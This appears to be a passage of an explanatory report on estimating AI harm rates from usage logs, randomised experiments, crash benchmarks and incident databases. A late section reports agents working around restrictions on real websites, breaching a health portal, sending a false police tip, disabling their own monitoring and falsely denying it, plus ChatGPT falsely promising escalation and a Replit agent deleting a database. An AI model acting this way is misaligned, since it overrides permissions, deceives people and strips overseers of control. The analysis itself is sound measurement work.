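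$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(e_a(U),\,m_a(U)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[e_a(U)]}$$

among requests that look alike. For model A this is 0.0225/0.5, or 4.5 percentage points, and for B it is −4.5 points. The bias disappears if the trait affects only the choice or only the outcome, but collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

Removing selection bias can also expose another error. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) used a production log with both clicks and likes, treating clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome that mattered. Perfectly correcting the selection bias led to worse decisions than the paper's own method did, because the router's pattern of choices had partly offset the mismatch between clicks and likes.

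### A log, an experiment and a replay

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data to deal with unrecorded traits. The log is large, but users chose the models. A small experiment assigns models at random and records how users score the outputs. A replay runs each model on stored requests to show what it would have produced.

Let $X$ be the request, $A$ the model, $M$ its output, $Y$ a score between 0 and 1, and $U$ the user's unrecorded traits. The experiment supplies the average score for each output to each request:

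$$r^\star(x,m) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x,\, M=m,\, \text{experiment}].$$

The replay supplies $p_{\text{sim}}(m \mid x,a)$, the probability that model $a$ writes output $m$ in reply to request $x$. Jin and Syrgkanis' theorem is that the model's true average score on that request is

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^\star(x,M)\big].$$

Averaging over requests gives the model's overall value, or its harm rate if $Y$ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.

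For example, suppose half of all readers rate brief summaries 0.9 and long ones 0.5, while the other half rate them 0.5 and 0.7. In a randomised experiment, brief summaries average 0.7 and long ones 0.6. In the replay, model A writes brief summaries 70% of the time and model B 20% of the time, so A's value is 0.67 and B's is 0.62. If the readers who prefer brief summaries all choose A and the others all choose B, the logged averages are 0.78 and 0.66, and the gap looks more than twice as large as it is.

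The log can't supply the scores for the formula either. Brief summaries average 0.81 in the log instead of 0.7, because most of them went to readers who like them.

The proof starts with the experiment. Random assignment makes the model independent of the user's traits. If those traits also have no influence on the output once the request and model are fixed, then $U$ is independent of $(A, M)$ given $X$. The people who scored a particular output are therefore typical of everyone who makes that request, and their average score is unbiased. The remaining steps carry this score over to live use, weight it by how often the model would produce each output, and average over requests. They need five assumptions in all:

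| Assumption | What it requires | An example it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Chance alone picks the model in the experiment | Users can switch back to their favourite |
| Valid replay | Replayed outputs match live ones and stay within the range the experiment covered | The live model used a document that nobody stored |
| Consistent outcomes | The same user would score the same output in the same way everywhere | The experiment uses a stricter rating form |
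| No hidden influence on outputs | The user affects the output only through the recorded request | The model remembers earlier chats |
| Same mix of requests | The experiment's requests match the population of interest | Volunteers bring easier work |

The model must also affect the score only through its output, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where users mark an answer down for arriving slowly. It applies only to models included in the experiment, so a new release needs new ratings, or at least an argument that its outputs resemble those already scored.

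A randomised experiment can rank models without a replay, because the average score of each randomly assigned model is unbiased. A replay makes fuller use of the data from a small experiment, because a score for one model's output also helps to evaluate any other model that would write something similar. Athey and colleagues describe an unobtrusive way to collect such scores. Two models answer each prompt, the user sees and rates one answer chosen at random, and the analyst keeps the features of both answers.

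### Why the log adds only precision

The proof never uses the log. However large it is, it can't replace the experiment, but it can reduce noise in the estimated scores. One of the six methods that Jin and Syrgkanis compare fits a model of the scores by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{error in the experiment} + \lambda\times\text{error in the log}.$$

It chooses $\lambda$ by testing predictions against experimental scores held out from the fit. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the log, and setting $\lambda=1$ relies on it completely. Values in between reduce noise but add some of the log's bias.

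Jin and Syrgkanis measure performance mainly by regret, the average amount by which the recommended model scores below the best model for each request. Their semi-synthetic test used news summaries with a known scoring rule, so they could calculate the true values. It covered 24 combinations of confounding strength, log size (2,000 or 20,000 rows) and experiment size (20 or 100 scores). The pooled method had the lowest regret in 12, the experiment alone in five and the log alone in four. Two other methods that correct a log-based prediction did best in the remaining three. Most of the winning margins were very small.

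The results also imply that a larger log can make recommendations worse. With 100 experimental scores and strong confounding, recommendations based only on the log were better than those based only on the experiment when the log had 2,000 rows, but worse when it had 20,000. The experiment-only result was the same in both cases, so the log-only recommendations must have become worse as the log grew.

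The summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarising systems and scores from a language-model judge. The pooled method did best overall. Its regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. With a log of 2,000 rows, the pooled method's regret was 0.0128 whether the experiment contained 20 scores or 200, while the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 scores and 0.0121 with 200. Under a sharper scoring rule that rewarded only near-perfect summaries, the experiment alone had lower average regret than the pooled method, at 0.0376 against 0.0423.

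A method can make good recommendations and still estimate rates inaccurately. When Jin and Syrgkanis estimated each system's average score with a log of 20,000 rows, the typical error was 0.048 whether they used the log alone or the pooled method. The most accurate method learned features from the log but took its scores only from the experiment, and its error was still 0.020. In a harm rate, that would be two percentage points, which is far too large an error for comparing models that cause harm in 1% of requests.

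The same method can do worse when the log lacks information that matters to the score. In the coding test, agents had written fixes for real software faults, and the score combined whether each fix worked with qualities such as its size and focus. When the score ignored whether fixes worked, learning features from the log gave a regret 0.0039 lower than the best method that used logged scores directly. When the score gave full weight to success, regret was 0.0415 higher, because the features held little information about whether fixes worked.

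Both real-task tests used real outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis built the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs. The tests therefore compare ways of using a log under known conditions, and don't show that the five assumptions hold in any live service.

### Why the theorem stops at one round

The theorem covers one request and one output. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first answer and on the user's unrecorded traits. An experienced programmer may spot a mistake and correct it, while a novice accepts it. The final output then depends on the user's skill as well as on the model and the original request, which breaks the fourth assumption. Replaying the stored messages with a different model doesn't help, because the user might have replied differently to that model's first answer.

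Agents have a similar problem even without a user. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested the shortcut of using existing logs to predict what happens when another model takes over a coding task partway through. In about 900 runs, Gonuguntla switched models 30% or 70% of the way through a task and let the new model continue in a rebuilt copy of the software environment. After an early switch, only 3–8% of the later steps in the old log matched what happened. A predictor based on the logs was wrong in all five cases where either it forecast a success or a success occurred.

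This was a small pilot with weak models, which solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs. The mismatch in steps is much better evidence than the five outcomes. Some of the mismatch was noise, because even when the same model continued from the early point, only 27% of the later steps matched for one model and 74% for the other. Rebuilding the environment worked well, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same status code as before. Researchers can therefore restart a coding task from the middle, but they can't reset a person to the middle of a conversation.

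### Capability claims drawn from usage

Laboratories also use logs to describe how capable their agents have become. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

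Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This is good evidence that something besides new models contributed to the longer turns, such as growing trust or more ambitious tasks. It is weaker evidence of unused ability, because a long turn may not succeed. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But as Anthropic acknowledges, that figure measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the model runs.

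Changes in the mix of users can also affect measured turn lengths. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. If newcomers double the number of turns but never let the agent run for 45 minutes, the share of turns longer than that halves, even if existing users change nothing. The study can therefore show how long Claude Code worked on the tasks people chose to give it, under the supervision they chose, but not how often it would succeed on the tasks they kept for themselves.

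Success rates measured from usage have the same limit. In an earlier edition of its usage study, Anthropic estimated that when customers' software called Claude directly, its success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For the chat app, Anthropic put that point at about 19 hours by extrapolating a straight line. METR, using a fixed set of tasks, estimated 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model available at the time. Chat users can break a task into steps, correct mistakes and avoid tasks they expect to fail, so the 19-hour figure describes people and the model working together on tasks those people chose.

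Anthropic warns that a better model may not look better on this measure, because users may respond by bringing harder work. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and 90% of its tasks are short. Its overall success rate is 75%. If its successor succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, but users bring equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls to 70%. The work people bring changes quickly. In Anthropic's study of coding expertise, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

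*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured what users asked of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. The share of individual users who sent at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated the hours from the prompts, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. The increase shows that people asked for much larger pieces of work, but it doesn't measure whether Codex completed them.

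Heavier use can also raise the share of users who send at least one request that large, even if the typical request stays the same. If 1% of requests are that large, a user who sends 10 a month has a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance.

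## Crash rates and AI incident counts

Road safety has a more consistent unit of exposure than chatbot safety, because a mile is the same length for every driver and odometers count miles accurately. But some miles are riskier than others, and a company that runs a driverless fleet strongly influences which ones its cars drive. The company decides which cities, streets and weather its cars will operate in, and its software chooses the route, while passengers choose the hour and the destination.

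Researchers usually compare a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same county. Suppose a county has a quiet district, where human drivers crash 3 times per million miles, and a busy one, where they crash 9 times. Human drivers cover 70% of their miles in the quiet district, so their overall rate is 4.8. A taxi fleet covers 70% of its miles in the busy district and crashes 6 times per million miles overall. Human drivers with the same mix of miles would crash 7.2 times, so the fleet's rate is 17% lower than theirs would be. Compared with the county-wide human rate, however, the fleet looks 25% worse.

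### Matching the fleet's streets and hours

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, make this correction for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They divide driving into slices, such as small areas or parts of the day, and calculate

$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s},$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the number of human crashes per mile in slice $s$ and $m_s$ is the number of miles the fleet drove there. The principle is the same as in reweighting a chatbot's log, except that the weights go on the human record instead of the system's.

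Their data covered 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024 and human crashes from 2022, in map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. Matching the fleet's locations changed the human crash rates as follows:

| Crashes involving | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police report | +38% | +14% | +21% |
| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| An airbag | +32% | +12% | +24% |
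| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

In San Francisco, the benchmark for police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The changes for deaths are too uncertain to interpret; the 90% interval for San Francisco runs from −12% to +34%.

A plain county average would therefore usually have made Waymo look worse than it was, but at first it made Waymo look better. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset neighbourhood, where human drivers crash less than in the rest of the city. The correction factor was then below 1, and it rose as the service spread to the north-east. In Arizona, the correction was 1% for an early fleet that operated only in the suburb of Chandler and 14% for the later fleet, which covered more of Phoenix. A company that starts on streets with low crash risk and expands when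 its cars do well could see its raw crash rate rise even if the cars drive no worse.

The hour of driving matters less than the place. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag, and lowered it by 2% for deaths. This calculation relied on human mileage from 2016. Chen and colleagues could not correct for place and hour together because they had no human mileage broken down by both.

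The adjustment doesn't account for differences in risk within a slice. Chen and colleagues expect large slices to bring the adjusted benchmark closer to the county average, which in San Francisco would understate the risk of the fleet's miles. The benchmark would overstate that risk if routing software avoids the most awkward junctions within a square kilometre, as it might. Waymo also stops service when fog, rain or blowing sand passes certain thresholds, although such weather has been rare where it operates.

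The corrected benchmark estimates how human drivers would do on the miles the fleet drives. To estimate how the fleet would do on the miles people drive, an analyst would have to reweight Waymo's own crash rates to the human mix of roads. Positivity fails on roads where Waymo doesn't drive, because there are no crash rates there to reweight.

### Waymo's figures and their limits

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports these crash rates per million miles, with a benchmark that matches its locations but not its hours:

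| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance.

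Errors in the benchmark are a bigger worry than chance, but the injury benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to reverse the result, and the largest location correction that Chen and colleagues found was 1.47. The benchmark also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. In San Francisco, removing both the allowance and the 2024 location correction would cut the reduction from 90% to about 80%. Waymo's cars are very probably involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile on these streets than the average driver is, but the exact percentage depends on choices that can't be settled from the data.

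A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would be 32% above the first rate and 24% below the second. Only the second comparison is fair, because a fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and the human benchmark.

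The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo describes a separate study of insurance claims, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. It gives no separate result for deaths, because the mileage is still too low for a reliable one. It also pools every software version, so a bad release might not show up in the figures. At the human benchmark rate, 10 million miles would produce 2.1 serious crashes on average. A new version as dangerous as the average driver would have a 12% chance of causing none in that distance.

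Most of this evidence comes from Waymo itself. Five Waymo employees wrote *Dynamic Benchmarks*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, took its mileage from Waymo's website. Waymo publishes the identification numbers of its crash reports and its mileage in each map cell, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but they have to trust the mileage. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the operator has the best data but also an interest in the result.

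In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) describes driving as the one field of AI that largely avoids the problem of a missing denominator, partly because companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But NHTSA's 2021 order required companies to report crashes, not miles, as Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. Waymo's figures have a denominator because Waymo chose to publish the miles its cars drove.

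### Driver assistance and shared control

A person using driver assistance shares the driving with the software and usually decides when to use it. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while a person supervises at all times. Goodall describes Tesla's quarterly safety reports as the only national source of crash rates for such systems.

Before November 2022, Tesla drivers used Level 2 automation almost only on freeways. Suppose Teslas crash 30 times per 100 million miles on freeways and 90 times on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If freeways make up 95% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles, the overall crash rate is 33 with Autopilot and 72 without it. Autopilot would appear to cut crashes by 54%, although the difference comes entirely from the type of road.

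Tesla's comparison group also has a problem. Until early 2021, Tesla divided driving without Autopilot into miles with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and miles without them. In January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised its past figures. Automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive, and in a 2016 survey of cars at service departments, 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. Goodall therefore expected the merged rate to be close to the old rate with active safety features, which averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles. Instead, the merged rate averaged 72.3, close to the old average of 69.7 without those features.

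If the merged rate is a weighted average of the two old rates, the share of miles with active safety features is

$$\frac{\text{merged rate} - \text{rate without}}{\text{rate with} - \text{rate without}}.$$

For the first quarter of 2020 this gives (61.3 − 64.1)/(44.1 − 64.1), or 14%, which would mean that drivers covered about six times as many miles without the features as with them. Goodall considers that very unlikely. In eight of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it combined, which is impossible for an average of the same data. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes that didn't meet its threshold, but these changes may not explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that Tesla left out some of the driving with active safety features when it revised the data.

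The revision makes Autopilot look better. In that quarter, Autopilot's crash rate was 51% below the old rate for manual driving with active safety features and 66% below the revised, merged rate.

Hand-backs to the driver can distort the rate further. Suppose a system has 20 crashes in 100 million miles while it is switched on, and another 15 in the 30 seconds after it hands control back. Drivers have 60 other crashes in 100 million miles of driving themselves. If analysts assign each crash to whoever had control at impact, the counts are 20 and 75, and the system appears 73% safer. If they assign the 15 late crashes to the system, the counts are 35 and 60, and it appears 42% safer. NHTSA's reporting rule reduces this problem by covering crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*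 explains.

Crashes that a driver prevented by taking over are missing from the count, whatever time window it uses. The crash rate of a Level 2 system is therefore the rate for the driver and the software together, and it can't show how often the software would crash without the driver.

California also required companies testing driverless cars there to report each hand-back, or "disengagement," along with their test mileage. Lin and colleagues note that the companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that the state did not design the reports to compare companies. A company could lower its rate by testing on easier roads or by telling its safety drivers to intervene less readily.

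### What an incident count mixes together

The law requires crash reports, but public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on what journalists write. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which held 1,460 incidents when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* appeared. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort news stories for its own monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

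The expected number of entries is roughly

$$C = E \times h \times r,$$

where $E$ is the amount of use, $h$ is the harm per use, and $r$ is the probability that a harm reaches the database. If the count doubles, any of the three could have doubled. Santoro, an adviser to a project that classifies AI incidents, argues that policy should respond very differently in each case.

The reporting probability $r$ is the product of the pass rates at six steps. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, 1.6% enter the database. If the share passing one step rises to 75%, the count grows by half with no change in harm. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers pass these steps more easily than slow harms spread over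 many people, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes.

Duplicate entries can inflate incident counts. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of an incident can create a second entry. Researchers searched the monitor for US chatbot cases involving self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

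### Estimating harm and exposure separately

The framework tries to separate $E$ from $h$. An analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happen per period?" The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. The result is one of four labels:

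| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Analysts can be most confident in official data, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst should give no label. Otherwise, the analyst attaches an uncertainty range to each estimate and simulates how often each label would result.

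Unlike a single estimate, a comparison of incident counts over time doesn't require knowing $r$, the share of harms that reach the record, if $r$ is the same in both periods. Whether it is 2% or 20%, it cancels out of the ratio. But $r$ can change between periods, for example if a widely reported lawsuit makes journalists look for similar cases, and then it no longer cancels.

NHTSA's records contain 537 driverless-vehicle incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. In the simulation, "Mitigating" has a probability of 91%.

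The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation. The researchers divided Waymo's estimated total by its share of the industry's mileage, which they took to be the average of 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% would give about 7.5. The rate falls either way, although changes in which companies drove, or where, could explain some of the fall.

Such data could also easily mislead, because the companies' shares of crash reports and miles aren't adjusted for where each company drives. Waymo accounted for 68% of the reports and about 49% of the miles, which would give it about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the other companies combined.

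The framework's main example concerns US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The estimate starts from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all US chatbot users gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers then multiplied these counts by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

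The result is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 of its 2024 level. The simulation gives a 59% probability to "Mitigating", 32% to no clear label and 10% to "Escalating".

The fall in estimated harm per conversation is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's test results, so the fall restates those results and extends them to other companies' chatbots. OpenAI also ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and replies in ordinary ones may be better. The incident databases can't provide a check. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and some of the 12 were general reports with estimated harms in the thousands.

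### A news database against mandatory reports

A direct test is possible in California, where companies testing driverless cars must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles. The paper borrows the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring, where officials classify an outbreak as emerging or declining even when case counts are unreliable. Its six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

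They applied the same classification rules to both sources over 85 months. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} = 0.062.$$

The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised this to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

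Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the AIID had no incident. The state received at least one collision report in every month, so the two sources could agree in at most 39 months, and they agreed in 13. The AIID also covers somewhat different events, because it includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The low kappa shows that the AIID is a poor substitute for California's reports, but reporting bias may not be the only reason.

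California also collects test mileage. Abraham and colleagues found that over the four years with mileage data, the number of AIID incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is only weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the reports behind the counts. From the AIID alone, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the start of deployment by its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023 as the main changes in risk. Two of these matched important shifts in the state's data. The result is promising, but the test was not blind, because the researchers did the reading themselves and also had the state's data. They mainly recovered the history of deployment, $E$, rather than harm per mile.

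### A registry of agent failures

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving coding agents and other AI agents, including a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. They state that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy".

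Their own figures show why. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 involved real harm, or 24%. But the share depends almost entirely on how an event became public. Across the full registry, the records divide as follows:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
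| Vulnerability reported to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers publish more demonstrations, the harmful share of records falls even though no agent has become safer. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share from 24% to 40%.

The same problem undermines the comparison between assistants and fully autonomous agents. Among the 336 records, the harmful share was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. But records on autonomous agents came more often from real events, while records on assistants came mostly from demonstrations and vulnerability reports. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted each group in the full registry to the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They warn that some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records.

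The registry also records each event or campaign once, however many people it affected, and contains few cases in which a safeguard worked, because people seldom report those. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They intend the registry to be used to check which kinds of failure a safety test leaves out, and this doesn't require a denominator.

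### How an incident changes later counts

An incident can change all three terms in $E \times h \times r$. Uber immediately suspended its driverless testing after a fatal crash in 2018, and Cruise left the market after an incident in October 2023. Withdrawals like these reduce exposure. They also end the system's record on a harmful outcome, which tends to make the record overstate the system's harm rate.

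A withdrawal also changes the industry's average crash rate. If one company has 4 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles and another has 12 per million over 10 million, the industry's rate is 5.3 per million. When the second company leaves, the rate falls to 4, even though the remaining cars are no safer than before.

A patch may reduce harm per use, but a fall in incidents afterwards is weak evidence that it did, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad month. If an agent causes incidents at random, averaging six a month, about one month in 12 will have ten or more, and those months will average 10.9. If a company releases a patch after each of them, incidents will fall by about 45% on average the following month, even if the patches do nothing.

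Closer scrutiny makes each harm more likely to be reported, so reports can increase while harm falls. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million uses a month and causes one harm per 100,000 uses, and 5% of the harms become public. That is 100 harms and five reports a month. After a scandal, use drops by 20%, a patch halves the harm per use, and journalists uncover 15% of cases. The chatbot then causes 40 harms a month, but the number of reports rises to six.

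Incident databases that draw on news coverage can also help create it. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AIID declared that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study".

For some harms, nobody can withdraw the system. People had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator became involved. After adjusting for media attention and exposure, Abraham and colleagues estimate that incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. They measured exposure by the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. That count reflects programmers' interest, not the number of fakes, so the estimate is a much less reliable rate than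 crashes per mile.

### The October 2026 disclosures

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

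These counts have no usable denominator, and the incident rate would depend heavily on which one was chosen. An agent might run a million times, have live internet access in 100,000 of those runs, and meet a restriction it could work around in 1,000. Ten incidents would then be one in 100,000 runs, one in 10,000 runs with internet access, or one in 100 encounters with a restriction. The last figure is the most informative about the agent's behaviour, but calculating it requires a record of every restriction the agent met, including those it respected. Santoro finds the same difficulty in medicine, where the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient visit in which it is active.

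The dates of the incidents don't reliably show a trend either. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how a Claude model sent false information to a police website about unsolved murders in July. Detecting and reporting it took two months. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. With delays this long, a list from mid-October would contain few incidents from August and September even if agents were misbehaving as often as in May.

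Agents can also interfere with the count. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI found these cases, but an agent that disables monitoring undetected makes its later actions less likely to be recorded, so worse behaviour could reduce the number of known incidents.

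The disclosures also cannot show which of the two companies is riskier, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will list more incidents than an equally risky company that does neither.

Both companies have since removed many of the opportunities for such incidents. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Incidents on outside websites should therefore become rarer even if the models work around restrictions as often as before. To find out whether the models still do so as often, the companies would have to count how often they meet restrictions inside the closed environments and how often they get around them.

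## Monitoring chatbots and agents so that rates can be estimated

To estimate a harm rate rather than just list incidents, a company also has to check unflagged conversations and agent runs. Monitoring often leaves these out because companies design it to find dangerous cases quickly.

### From traffic to a reviewed conversation

Suppose a chatbot company stores its conversations, runs a classifier to flag those that look dangerous, and has people review the flagged ones. Each step affects which harms are counted. Some traffic may never be stored. The classifier misses some harmful conversations and flags many harmless ones. If there are too many flags to review, staff may read the most alarming first and never reach the rest, so the share of reviewed conversations that are harmful will be higher than the share among all flagged conversations. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts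 as harm.

A flag doesn't guarantee that a person will review the conversation. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that he had to save the world. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

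### Sampling what the classifier did not flag

A company can correct for the classifier's misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. Take a month with 1,000,000 conversations. The classifier flags 10,000, and reviewers read them all and find 400 harmful. They also read 990 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 2 harmful. Each of those 990 stands for 1,000 unflagged conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations is

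$$400 + \frac{990{,}000}{990}\times 2 = 2{,}400,$$

or 0.24%. The flags alone would give 0.04%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, except that the weights come from the probability of review, which the company sets itself and therefore knows exactly.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on two conversations. The exact 95% interval for 2 harms in 990 runs from 0.024% to 0.73%. Applying that interval to all unflagged conversations and adding the 400 known harms gives a range of roughly 0.06% to 0.76%. Even the lower end is well above 0.04%. If the reviewers had found no harm in the sample, the upper end would still have been 0.41%.

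The random sample also keeps an improvement in the classifier from looking like a rise in the chatbot's harm rate. By the central estimate, the classifier catches 400 of 2,400 harms, or 17%. If an update doubled that share, the rate from flags alone would double to 0.08%, while the two-part estimate would stay at 0.24% on average.

### Where to spend the reviews

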